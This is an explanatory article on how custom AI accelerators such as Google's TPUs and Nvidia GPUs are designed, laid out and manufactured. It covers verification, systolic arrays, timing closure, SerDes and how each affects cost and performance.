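# Custom AI accelerators and Nvidia GPUs: how design, layout and foundry management shape cost and performance

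## What goes into making an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, especially the multiplication of large matrices, far faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Companies that train and run AI models buy hundreds of thousands of accelerators and wire them together in data centers. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units) from Nvidia, which sells them to any buyer and holds about 70% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A growing minority are custom accelerators, also called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or XPUs, which a company commissions for its own workloads. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, Meta has MTIA and Microsoft has Maia. OpenAI committed to a chip of its own in October 2025.

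None of these companies, Nvidia included, owns a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, which for AI accelerators is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). An accelerator's cost and performance depend on the many jobs between the first specification and the server rack, and on which firm does each one.

### From specification to tape-out

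*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists thirteen stages in making a chip. In the first, planners decide what the chip is for, set targets for its speed, power draw, silicon area and cost, and set a deadline. The deadline is important because, where performance doubles every few years, a chip that arrives a year late may no longer be worth producing.

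Architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each one a budget of area and bandwidth. An accelerator needs matrix-multiplication engines, on-chip memory, controllers for the memory beside the chip, and links to other accelerators. The architects simulate many variants before they settle on one, because widening the matrix engines is pointless if the memory cannot supply data fast enough.

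Next, engineers write the logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between small stores of bits on every tick of the chip's clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large designs is original. The rest consists of licensed blocks for standard jobs such as connecting to a memory chip.

Checking that the logic works takes longer than writing it. Verification engineers simulate the design with millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For a few critical properties, they use software that can prove the property holds for every possible input, though this becomes impractical on large blocks. Verification can take up to 70% of a project's total effort. The team freezes the RTL once the tests have covered enough of the design and no known serious bugs remain. Before the freeze, software engineers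 load the design onto emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the new chip at a small fraction of its speed. This lets them boot an operating system on the design months before the chip is made.

Synthesis software turns the frozen RTL code into a netlist, which lists millions of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of ready-made cells, usually the foundry's own. Each library belongs to one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's N3 or N2. Layout engineers assign each block a region of the chip, place the cells, run wires between them and build the network that carries the clock signal. They then check the layout against the foundry's rules, which number more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometer generation (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). When the layout passes, the team sends it to the foundry,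 a step called tape-out. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the time from RTL to tape-out at 12 to 24 months.

### From wafer to server

The foundry first makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip onto a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. Workers and machines coat the wafer, expose it to light through a mask, etch away what the pattern does not protect, and repeat this for each layer. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to the first silicon in one passage and three to four months for making wafers in another. A customer can pay to have its wafers processed ahead of other customers' orders.

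A finished wafer carries many copies of the same design, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. The printing machines can expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at a time, so designers who want more silicon than that have to join several dies in one package, the housing that protects the silicon and connects it to the outside. AMD's MI455X, a rival to Nvidia's GPUs, spreads 320 billion transistors over 12 logic dies. The package of a large AI accelerator normally also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC's method of joining the dies and memory is called CoWoS.

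The first chips back from the foundry are rarely sold. Engineers test them on boards for faults and work around what they can in software. Fixing the remaining faults requires a respin, which means changing the layout and buying new masks. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a respin costs $50–100 million and delays the chip by 6–12 months.

In volume production, test machines check every chip. The share that works is the yield, which engineers track separately for dies and for finished packages. Yield depends on the design as well as the factory. If a chip has many identical cores, the maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Wong and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs almost never ship with every processing block enabled. Makers also run chips hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to find the ones that would fail early. Chips that pass are mounted on boards, which go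 into servers. Nvidia sells some of its Blackwell generation as whole liquid-cooled racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

### Fixed costs and costs per chip

Some of this spending happens once per design and some of it happens again with every chip. Call the fixed cost $F$ and the number of working chips $N$. Let $W$ be the price of a processed wafer, $d$ the number of dies on it, $y$ the die yield, $k$ the number of dies in a package, $M$ the cost of memory, packaging and testing for one package, and $p$ the package yield. Then, roughly,

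$$\text{cost per chip} = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{kW}{d\,y} + M\right).$$

The first term depends on how many chips are made. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of a mask set at about $40 million and the cost of designing an Nvidia chip at more than $100 million, while Wong and colleagues put the cost of a complex new chip in the hundreds of millions. A fixed cost of $300 million would add $3,000 to each chip in a run of 100,000 and $300 in a run of a million.

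The second term covers area and yield. A layout that is 5% smaller gives about 5% more chips from each wafer. A failed package can cost more than the packaging itself, because good dies and expensive memory can be lost with it. In May 2026, *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* reported, based on the analyst's own industry checks, that Intel's new packaging method had reached a 90% yield in validation, against an industry norm above 98% for the older method Intel uses as its benchmark. If every failed package were a total loss, each good package would cost about 9% more at a 90% yield than at 98%. Kuo warns that validation yield is not production yield, so the 9% illustrates how sensitive cost is to yield and is not a forecast.

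### Three kinds of work

The stages fall into three jobs that a company can do itself or pay someone else to do.

Front-end design consists of deciding what the chip does, writing its logic and checking it. It runs from the specification to the RTL freeze. Back-end design, or physical design, turns the frozen logic into a layout and ends at tape-out. Foundry management is the work a company must do to get working chips from other companies' factories. The company orders wafers, packaging and memory, raises the yield, arranges the tests, and takes the loss if the chips fail or don't sell.

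These stages overlap. A signal that arrives too late in the layout can send engineers back to rewrite logic, and a bug found after the RTL freeze requires a formal change and new checks. Foundry management also begins long before manufacturing, since suppliers want forecasts of wafers, memory and packaging while the chip is still being planned. Even so, the RTL freeze gives the layout team a fixed design to work from, so it is a natural point for one firm to hand over to another. Google's early TPUs are an example. Google did most of the design, with help from the chip company Broadcom that varied by generation. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* calls Broadcom's role "mid and back-end collaboration". TSMC made the chips.

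### The other meaning of "front end" and "back end"

People who run chip factories use the same two terms for stages of manufacturing. The OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* uses "front-end manufacturing" to mean wafer processing and "back-end manufacturing" to mean assembly, testing and packaging. So "back end" can refer either to laying out a chip before it is made or to packaging it afterward.

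Reports on the TPU use "back-end" in both senses, sometimes about the same chip. Kuo writes that TSMC still wants the "back-end packaging orders" for an upcoming TPU, and he uses "back-end output" to mean the number of packages Intel can produce. Wccftech's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* covers the same TPU but uses "back-end design" to mean layout by an outside design firm. A reader who took "back-end" to mean layout in Kuo's post would wrongly conclude that Intel was laying out Google's chip. "Back-end" usually refers to layout when it appears with "design", and to factory work when it appears with "orders", "output" or "capacity".

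### Nvidia as the baseline

Nvidia does both the front-end and back-end design of its GPUs and deals with the foundry directly, so its arrangement is the simplest one to compare the others with.

Wong and colleagues list Nvidia, Apple and AMD among the few firms that see a new TSMC process node three years or more before production and influence its rules. These firms have departments that work with TSMC on their own cell libraries, which can improve speed, power and area by as much as 15% over the standard libraries. A company has little use for its own cell library unless it also does its own layout.

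Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names its suppliers. TSMC and Samsung make the wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory; and contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Nvidia's suppliers buy most of the raw materials. When demand is growing, Nvidia may secure capacity by placing orders it cannot cancel, paying premiums or putting down deposits.

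Those commitments can lead to large losses. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchases it had already committed to. A firm that manages its own foundry orders bears such a loss alone unless its contracts require others to share it.

In return, Nvidia keeps the whole difference between what it pays its suppliers and what its customers pay. The usual measure of this is gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the direct cost of making the product. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin was 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, down from 75.0% the year before, partly because of the H20 charge. Direct costs therefore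 took about $29 of every $100 in sales. The figure covers the whole company, including gaming cards and networking, so it is not the margin on any one GPU. It is also not all profit, because Nvidia pays for research and development out of it, and 31,000 of its roughly 42,000 employees do that work.

### Why "ASIC versus GPU" misleads

Writers on AI hardware usually sort accelerators by type. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes GPUs as general-purpose and flexible, and ASICs as specialized and best suited to stable, high-volume work. This distinction has some basis, since Nvidia sells one programmable architecture for AI, video games, scientific computing and cars, while a TPU cannot render video games.

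The contrast between ASICs and GPUs is a weak guide, though, to what happens inside a data center. In 2017 Nvidia introduced its first GPU with Tensor Cores, units that multiply matrices, and it describes that GPU as built "from the ground-up" for AI. Google's Ironwood TPU also multiplies matrices, using 256-by-256 units. Patel and Singh treat matrix engines as essential to any accelerator for language models. They also find that when a model is generating text, either type of chip is usually limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory, which the label "ASIC" or "GPU" doesn't indicate.

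Custom accelerators and Nvidia GPUs also come off the same production lines, so being custom does not make an accelerator's silicon cheaper. The research group Epoch AI traces the main dies in accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to TSMC's 3-to-5-nanometer wafers. TSMC makes chips for all five of the big custom-chip buyers, according to Tom's Hardware.

Custom accelerators and GPUs differ more clearly in who designs the chip, who buys it, and who earns a margin in between. The OECD separates "fabless firms", which design chips to sell, from "system firms", which design them for their own products and services. Nvidia belongs in the first group and Google, as the designer of the TPU, mostly in the second. Google does not pay Nvidia's margin on a TPU, but it does pay TSMC's, and it pays a design partner's margin on any work it hires that partner to do. The distinction between the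 two groups has blurred because Google now rents TPUs to outsiders on a very large scale. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to as many as a million of them. In its annual report, Nvidia lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors and also counts every major cloud provider as a customer.

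## Front-end design: deciding what the chip computes

Accelerator architects start with the circuits that multiply matrices. Google's TPUs use a few very large matrix engines, while Nvidia's GPUs use many small ones. This choice affects how much control logic engineers must write and check, and how well the chip runs models invented after it was designed.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

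When an ordinary processor multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes into control logic and moving numbers around. The arithmetic itself uses little energy. Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's designers, said in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 picojoules in older 45-nanometer silicon.

A systolic array, an idea from the 1970s, avoids most of the overhead. It is a grid of identical cells, each with a multiplier, an adder and a little storage, and each wired only to its neighbors. Numbers move one cell on each clock tick, so a number fetched once passes through a whole row of cells that all use it. Jouppi estimates that a 256-by-256 array reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation by a factor of more than 10.

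A two-by-two array is enough to show the method. Suppose it has to compute

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the four cells first loads one number from the second matrix and keeps it. The first matrix then enters from the left. Its first column goes into the top row of cells, and its second column goes into the bottom row one tick later. On each tick, a cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its stored number and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the number from the left on to the right.

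| Tick | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The finished entries, in bold, leave the array from the bottom row. The array fetched each of the eight inputs once, used it twice, and wrote no partial sums back to memory.

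Half the places in the table are empty, because the array takes time to fill and drain. Passing $r$ rows of input through an $n$-by-$n$ array takes $r+2n-2$ ticks, and each cell works for only $r$ of them. With 128 rows and a 128-wide array, the cells would be busy about a third of the time. In practice the loss is much smaller. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models, explains that the array can take in new weights and inputs while it finishes the old ones, so the start-up delay occurs only once. The matrices must also be big enough to fill the array, since a 128-by-128 weight matrix fills only a quarter of a 256-by-256 array.

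### Writing the logic and checking it

Engineers write RTL in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Leaving out the logic that loads the weight, one cell of the array needs only a few lines:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  x_right  <= x_left;
  sum_down <= sum_above + x_left * weight;
end
```

These two assignments take effect together on every clock tick, in every copy of the cell, whereas lines in an ordinary program run one after another. Engineers write the cell once and have the software repeat it 16,384 times for a 128-by-128 array.

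Even one cell has too many possible inputs to test them all. A TPU's cells multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a 32-bit sum, which gives $2^{64}$ combinations. Testing every combination at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, so verification engineers rely on random tests and sometimes proofs.

Once engineers trust one cell, they can trust most of the array, because it repeats the same cell. Control logic is harder to check, since its behavior depends on timing and on what the rest of the chip is doing. The designers of TPU v2, Google's first training chip, left much of it out. TPU v2 has plain on-chip memory, and the compiler (the software that translates a model into the chip's instructions) decides in advance what goes there. Most processors instead have a cache, whose circuits decide during a run which data to keep on the chip. The Next Platform's *What Chip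 Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team* reports that the designers credit the use of plain memory with simpler hardware and more predictable software control.

Correct logic can still give wrong answers if the silicon is flawed or wears out, so front-end designers also add circuits that detect faults. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A self-test engine inside Ironwood's matrix units runs test patterns in the factory and later in the data center. Another circuit repeats randomly chosen vector calculations when the hardware would otherwise be idle, and Google says this circuit has found faulty chips that every other test missed. Ironwood's matrix units also have a spare row, a technique memory makers use to raise yield.

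### How a GPU organizes the same work

A GPU spreads its matrix units over many small processors. Programmers divide a job into thousands of threads, and hardware schedulers choose which groups of threads run in each clock cycle. When one group is waiting for data, another runs in its place. This keeps the arithmetic units busy without a detailed plan in advance, but the schedulers use chip area and power. The software launches the work as a series of small programs called kernels. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), notes that each launch causes a delay and that sending intermediate results to memory between kernels wastes energy. GPU programmers therefore merge kernels where they can.

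A training TPU has just two large cores. Google calls each one a TensorCore, a name easily confused with Nvidia's Tensor Core, which is a single small matrix unit. In TPU v2, each core reads 322-bit instructions, and each instruction directs the scalar, vector and matrix units together, on a schedule the compiler has already worked out. In one recent design, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, a single control unit directs 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four matrix arrays. This saves hardware but works less well for calculations whose steps depend on the data. A sixth-generation TPU also has about 128 MiB of vector memory on the chip, close to the arithmetic units, according to *E3J* (2026), a paper on software that runs on both TPUs and GPUs. That memory can hold much larger working sets than a GPU's shared memory.

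Planning everything in advance works best when matrix sizes are known, but requests to a chatbot vary in length. As Xu and colleagues explain, a TPU operator can pad short requests, which wastes arithmetic; use a compiler that handles varying sizes but may produce slower code; or sort requests by size and switch between precompiled programs.

### The first TPU and its rivals

Google started work on the first TPU in late 2013 and announced it in May 2016. The chip could run trained models but could not train them, and its single array had 256 by 256 cells. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared it with an Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU. The TPU had about 30 times the performance per watt of the GPU and 80 times that of the processor.

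The TPU's large early advantage came mostly from having a matrix engine when the alternatives had none, so those ratios don't show how a TPU compares with a current GPU. The K80 came before Nvidia's Tensor Cores and had no matrix units. Google's engineers now list matrix arrays, low-precision number formats and HBM among six features of the TPU that other training accelerators share.

### What changed between TPU v5p and Trillium

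Comparing two chips made on the same manufacturing process helps show what front-end design adds today. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, has twice the peak throughput of TPU v5p and uses significantly less power, with the same TSMC N5 node and a similar area of silicon. They credit larger arrays, which Google expanded from 128-by-128 to 256-by-256, raising the number of multipliers in each from 16,384 to 65,536.

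But the number of arrays fell by the same factor, from eight to two. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* page lists two cores with four arrays each. Its *TPU v6e* page (v6e is another name for Trillium) lists one core with two arrays, and *E3J* gives the same count.

| | TPU v5p | Trillium (v6e) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix arrays | 8 of 128×128 | 2 of 256×256 |
| Multipliers in total | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 459 | 918 |
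| Clock rate this implies | 1.75 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| HBM capacity | 95 GiB | 32 GB |
| HBM bandwidth (GB per second) | 2,765 | 1,638 |

The implied clock rates come from a simple formula. Each multiplier, with its adder, does two operations per tick, so

$$\text{peak throughput} = 2 \times \text{multipliers} \times \text{clock rate}.$$

The formula works for older TPUs. For TPU v2, which had 32,768 multipliers and ran at 700 MHz, it gives 46 trillion operations per second, which matches Google's figure. It is also correct for TPU v3. For Trillium, it gives a clock speed of 3.5 GHz, which is hard to believe for a chip that doubled its throughput and cut its power.

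A likelier explanation is that Trillium's arrays do twice as much per clock cycle as their published size suggests. The Next Platform's *Lots Of Questions On Google’s “Trillium” TPU v6, A Few Answers* guessed in 2024 that Google had found a way to "double pump" a 256-by-256 array, and the figures for TPU v5e, a smaller chip, fit that guess. DatacenterDynamics reported that, at Trillium's launch, Google claimed 4.7 times the peak throughput of v5e and credited both larger arrays and a faster clock. TPU v5e has four 128-by-128 arrays, and its peak of 197 trillion operations per second implies a 1.5 GHz clock. If Trillium does four times as much per cycle as v5e, its clock needs to be only 17% faster, or 1.75 GHz, which matches v5p's.

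Ironwood's specifications have the same gap. Jouppi and colleagues list four 256-by-256 arrays for 16-bit numbers, which would need a 4.4 GHz clock to reach the stated peak, but their 8-bit figures imply a 2.2 GHz clock. This is still an inference from published numbers, and Google has not confirmed it on any of these specification pages.

So bigger arrays alone do not explain the doubling, though they may have helped make it possible. An array takes in data through the cells on its left edge, so eight 128-wide arrays need 1,024 new inputs every clock cycle, while two 256-wide arrays need 512. Halving that traffic saves power and wiring, which the designers could use for more arithmetic.

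Comparing the two chips is also not a controlled experiment. Google had not published process nodes or die sizes for its recent TPUs when The Next Platform looked in 2024, so "same node, similar area" is best read as an analysts' estimate. Google's architects also chose to put more of Trillium's budget into arithmetic and less into memory, giving it about a third of v5p's memory and 59% of its memory bandwidth. To keep Trillium's arithmetic units busy, software has to do about 560 operations for every byte it fetches from HBM, compared with 166 on v5p. Training and reading long prompts can reach such ratios, but generating text usually cannot, so a single Trillium could well be slower than v5p at generation.

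### Designing for models that do not exist yet

A specialized chip saves silicon by omitting what its workload doesn't need. TPU v2 replaced the usual 32-bit multiplications with multiplications in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which uses eight bits for a number's scale and seven for its digits. Multiplier circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of digits. Both formats also have a leading digit that isn't stored, so a bfloat16 multiplier handles 8 by 8 bits and a standard 32-bit one handles 24 by 24, which takes about nine times as many one-bit products. According to Jouppi, Google's software was already storing numbers this way, and adding up the products in 32 bits gave identical results. Google also recompiles its software for every new TPU, so the hardware does not have to run programs compiled for older chips, as an ordinary processor must.

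Designers risk leaving out something the next models need. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that it takes two to three years to design, make and deploy an accelerator. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated about four years from development to large-scale deployment. Google's workload has changed greatly over such periods. In 2016, simple multilayer networks made up 61% of it. Recurrent networks, then common for language, have since almost disappeared. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, made up 60% of the workload by 2022 and 74% in 2026. Google had already deployed TPU v2 when transformers came into use.

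The basic layout of TPU v2 nevertheless survived through Ironwood. Transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a chip built around that operation still suited them. This is Google's own account, and it covers only the training chips. SemiAnalysis reports a worse outcome for the TPU v4i, which Google designed to run trained models. By 2023 it could not run PaLM, then among the company's best language models. Some startups fared worse after designing chips around one type of model.

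Nvidia also has to guess what future workloads will need. SemiAnalysis argues that the A100, a GPU from the same period as TPU v4, could not have been designed with large language models in mind. If Nvidia guesses wrong, programmers can usually write a kernel for the new operation and run it on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Xu and colleagues explain that if a narrowly specialized chip lacks the operation, the system may have to send the data to the host processor, which takes time and energy.

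Google has hedged by adding small specialized blocks to its TPUs. Its SparseCores look up entries in the huge tables that recommendation systems use, and they typically take up only about 5% of a TPU's area and power. When transformers became dominant, engineers also used the SparseCores to combine results from many chips. In April 2026 Google specialized further by splitting its eighth generation into two chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that TPU 8t, for training, keeps the SparseCores, while TPU 8i, for running models, replaces them with an engine built for combining results. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay of such operations by a factor of five. TPU 8i also has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as 8t, so it can keep more of a conversation's stored data close to the arithmetic units.

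Making two chips instead of one means paying for two designs, spreading each design's cost over fewer units, and getting two forecasts right. Google designed both chips with its AI lab, Google DeepMind, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. That should give the architects early notice of what the lab's next models will need, an advantage that a chip company serving many customers cannot easily match.

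### What front-end design costs

Most of the money goes to engineers, and the rest to design software, licensed blocks, and the servers and emulators that run the tests. Public estimates do not separate this stage from layout. Kundojjala and colleagues' figure of more than $100 million for an Nvidia chip covers the whole design. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, 200 engineers would cost $160 million over two years. If verification took 70% of their time, the upper end of Wong and colleagues' range, it would cost $112 million.

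Compilers and kernels are a separate expense that continues for as long as people use the chip. Leaving out caches and schedulers moves some work from the hardware team to the compiler team. Google has used its XLA compiler for every generation since TPU v2, so some of that investment carries over. Trillium's larger arrays made this harder. According to xpu.pub, keeping the arrays at 128 by 128 had helped programmers reuse their code across generations.

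Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* shows how much software can speed up an unchanged chip. The company ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, on four Trillium chips with an existing open-source program. While processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), the chips reached 32% of their peak throughput. One cause was a badly chosen setting that made the chips fetch the same data from memory at least 32 times. Changing it cut that step from 1.54 milliseconds to 0.26. The engineers also wanted the chips to exchange data while they calculated. XLA's automatic version of this saved only about a third of the time they had hoped for, so they rewrote other kernels by hand. In the end the chips reached 63% of peak and processed about 36,700 tokens a second, up from 18,200. Software alone doubled the speed on this task, matching the increase in peak throughput from v5p to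 Trillium.

The best way to save money on hardware design is to reuse logic that already works. According to The Next Platform, the TPU team had a limited budget and few engineers, and sorted its goals into those where the chip had to excel and those where it only had to work. The team took the same approach with TPU v3, making only small changes to the logic because most of the engineers were still busy getting TPU v2 to run. They kept the same 16-nanometer technology, doubled the number of matrix arrays and raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz, which together increased peak throughput from 46 to 123 trillion operations per second. The extra arrays needed hardly any new logic but did take up space on the chip, and Jouppi credits the physical design with making room for them.

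## Back-end design: turning logic into a layout

RTL code does not specify where each register sits on the chip, and signals take longer to travel between registers that are farther apart. Wong and colleagues note that on advanced process nodes, the wires delay a signal more than the logic gates do. Two teams can therefore start from the same RTL and produce chips that differ in speed, power and size.

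### From netlist to wires

Synthesis software picks a cell for every logic function. The library for a node such as TSMC's N2 holds tens of thousands of cells, many of which do the same job at different strengths. A stronger cell can drive more wires and inputs, but it leaks more power. Setting the speed target too tight makes the software fill the netlist with large, leaky cells, while setting it too loose leaves slow paths in the layout, where they are harder to fix. Another program then proves that the netlist computes the same function as the RTL, and engineers repeat the proof after any later step that changes the gates.

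In floorplanning, the team decides where the big blocks go: the matrix arrays, the on-chip memories, and the circuits that connect to HBM and to other chips. If a matrix array is far from the memory that feeds it, thousands of wires have to cross the die, and later steps can do little to shorten them. A poor floorplan can also leave gaps too narrow to use, which makes the die larger. Teams often discover such mistakes only after routing, and then have to repeat weeks of work.

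Engineers also plan a metal mesh that carries power to every cell. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts needs more than 1,300 amperes, so a resistance of 56 millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by a tenth. Gates slow down when their voltage sags, and the sag is worst around dense, busy circuits such as matrix units. Wider power wires reduce the sag, but they use space that signal wires need.

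Placement software next positions each of the millions of cells to keep total wire length short. Packing the cells too tightly leaves too little room for the wires between them, while spreading them too far apart makes the die larger.

The clock signal needs its own network, a branching tree of wires and amplifiers that reaches every register. The signal should arrive everywhere at nearly the same moment, because any difference in arrival time, known as skew, usually uses up part of the clock period. The tree also switches every clock cycle, so an oversized one wastes power.

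Routing software then connects everything through as many as 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor. The lowest layers have thin wires for short connections, and the top ones have thick wires for power and the main clock lines. Where too many wires need to pass through the same area, some have to take longer routes, which slows their signals, or engineers have to move the cells apart, which enlarges the die. During these steps, engineers also link the registers into long chains so that test machines can load patterns and read out the results. If the test circuits are poor, a defective chip may pass its factory tests and then give wrong answers in a data center.

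### Timing closure

A signal has to leave one register, pass through gates and wires, and settle at the next register before the clock ticks again. The clock period $T$ therefore has to satisfy

$$T \ge t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{gates}} + t_{\text{wires}} + t_{\text{setup}} + t_{\text{skew}},$$

where $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how long the signal must hold steady before the tick. Suppose the target is 2.0 GHz, which allows 0.5 nanoseconds. One path spends 0.04 ns leaving its register, 0.25 in gates, 0.14 in wires and 0.04 on setup, and loses 0.03 to skew. It just fits. If the placement software then puts two of its cells too far apart and the wires take 0.24 ns, the path needs 0.6 ns, and the top clock speed becomes

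$$f_{\max} = \frac{1}{0.6\ \text{ns}} \approx 1.67\ \text{GHz}.$$

Every circuit on that clock has to slow down with it, even if all the other paths are fast enough. An accelerator designed for 900 trillion operations per second would reach only 750 trillion. Engineers would say this path has a slack of −0.1 ns. Removing all such shortfalls is called timing closure.

To speed up a slow path, back-end engineers can move its cells closer together, swap in stronger ones, or add amplifiers along a wire. If the next path finishes 0.1 ns early, they can delay the clock at the register between the two paths by that amount, which gives the slow path more time. Adding a register in the middle of the path also works, but it changes the RTL, so the front-end team has to get involved again. If the chip already exists, its owner can raise the voltage to make the gates faster. Switching power rises with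 the square of the voltage, so a 10% increase in voltage raises switching power by about 21% at the same clock speed.

Signals can also arrive too early and overwrite a value before the register has stored it. Slowing the clock does not fix this, because the same clock edge triggers both events. Engineers have to find these paths before tape-out and add cells that only delay the signal.

The layout has to work on slow and fast silicon, in hot and cold chips, and at high and low voltage. A cell library for a nominal 0.75 volts might also include data for 0.675 and 0.825 volts. A change that fixes a slow path at low voltage can make a signal arrive too early at high voltage, so the team goes through many rounds of fixes, and tape-out is delayed if those fixes keep creating new problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars.

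### Sign-off

Before tape-out, a separate set of programs checks the finished layout. One compares every shape with the foundry's rules. Another extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and confirms that it matches the netlist, since a single unintended connection can ruin the chip. The team repeats the timing analysis across all operating conditions, then checks how far the voltage drops when many circuits switch at once. If they underestimate the drop, the manufactured chip runs slower than predicted or needs more voltage. They also look for wires carrying enough current to gradually move the copper atoms, since these wires can break after months or years of use.

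Bugs found this late are cheaper to fix if the layout team has scattered unused spare cells across the die. The team can then repair a logic bug by connecting some of the spares, which, according to Wong and colleagues, requires new masks only for the lowest metal layer. A timing fix that changes cell sizes may require a whole new mask set.

### Licensed circuits and SerDes

A company that hires a design partner for back-end work pays for engineers' time and may also pay for circuits the partner already owns. The most important of these are usually the SerDes, which send data between chips.

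Inside a chip, data moves along thousands of parallel wires at one or two billion clock cycles per second. A package has too few connections to extend all those wires outside the chip. A serializer therefore merges many slow streams into a fast one and sends it over a single pair of wires, and a deserializer on the next chip splits it up again. Together, the two circuits are called a SerDes. AMD's MI455X has SerDes that run at 224 gigabits per second. Competition has since moved to 448 gigabits per second, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Google reportedly deepen ASIC ties as SerDes race hits 448G*.

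A 224-gigabit link typically uses four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits and lasts about 9 picoseconds. Signals cross a circuit board at roughly half the speed of light, so each pulse is about 1.3 millimeters long and a 30-centimeter connection holds more than 200 at once. The board weakens high frequencies more than low ones, which makes the pulses spread and overlap. The receiver boosts the weakened frequencies and subtracts what remains of earlier pulses. No separate clock signal is sent, so the receiver also recovers each pulse's timing from the data. Error-correcting codes repair most of the remaining errors.

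Few firms design SerDes well at the highest speeds. The circuits handle tiny differences in voltage and time, and the shape of the layout changes how they behave, so specialists draw much of it by hand instead of using placement software. They must redo much of this work for each process node. Simulation misses some effects, so they also need test chips, and each attempt takes months. The finished circuit must then work with other companies' switches, cables and optical parts. A supplier can afford this work more easily if it sells the same SerDes in many products.

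Wong and colleagues write that buyers can use Broadcom's "excellent high speed IO" if Broadcom also handles the rest of the chip design. A buyer that wants those circuits may therefore have to give Broadcom the layout work too, even if another firm would charge less. The alternatives are to license SerDes from a specialist such as Alphawave, choose another partner that has its own, or build up an in-house team over several years.

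Slow SerDes can reduce performance as much as a poor layout. To send one terabyte per second, a chip needs 36 lanes at 224 gigabits per second or 72 at 112, before any allowance for error correction. The extra lanes take up room along the edge of the die and in the package. If there is no room for them, the chip has half the bandwidth. Suppose each training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and then 20 of waiting for data from other chips. With links half as fast, the step takes 120 milliseconds instead of 100, and throughput falls by a sixth, the same loss as from the 0.6 ns path. Software can hide some of the waiting by overlapping it with calculation. Extra engineers can usually fix a slow path before tape-out, but they can't produce a new generation of SerDes in that time.

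### Whether layout is a commodity

Synopsys and Cadence make the layout software used for nearly every advanced chip, so design houses work with much the same tools and foundry rules. If their layouts were also much the same, buyers could choose the cheapest design house.

In Practise's *Alphawave* (2023), an interview with an anonymous customer who once made a chip at Google, gives this view some support. The customer called Broadcom the most expensive design house for turning RTL into a finished layout, and said Google was willing to pay $10 million for work that Uniquify, a small firm that takes overflow work from Broadcom and Marvell, would have done for under $1 million. The customer also said that GUC, a Taiwanese design house with ties to TSMC, had poorer documentation and a language barrier, while Broadcom's engineers were nearby in the San Francisco Bay Area and easy to talk to.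 Broadcom also had its own SerDes, so the two prices may not cover the same work.

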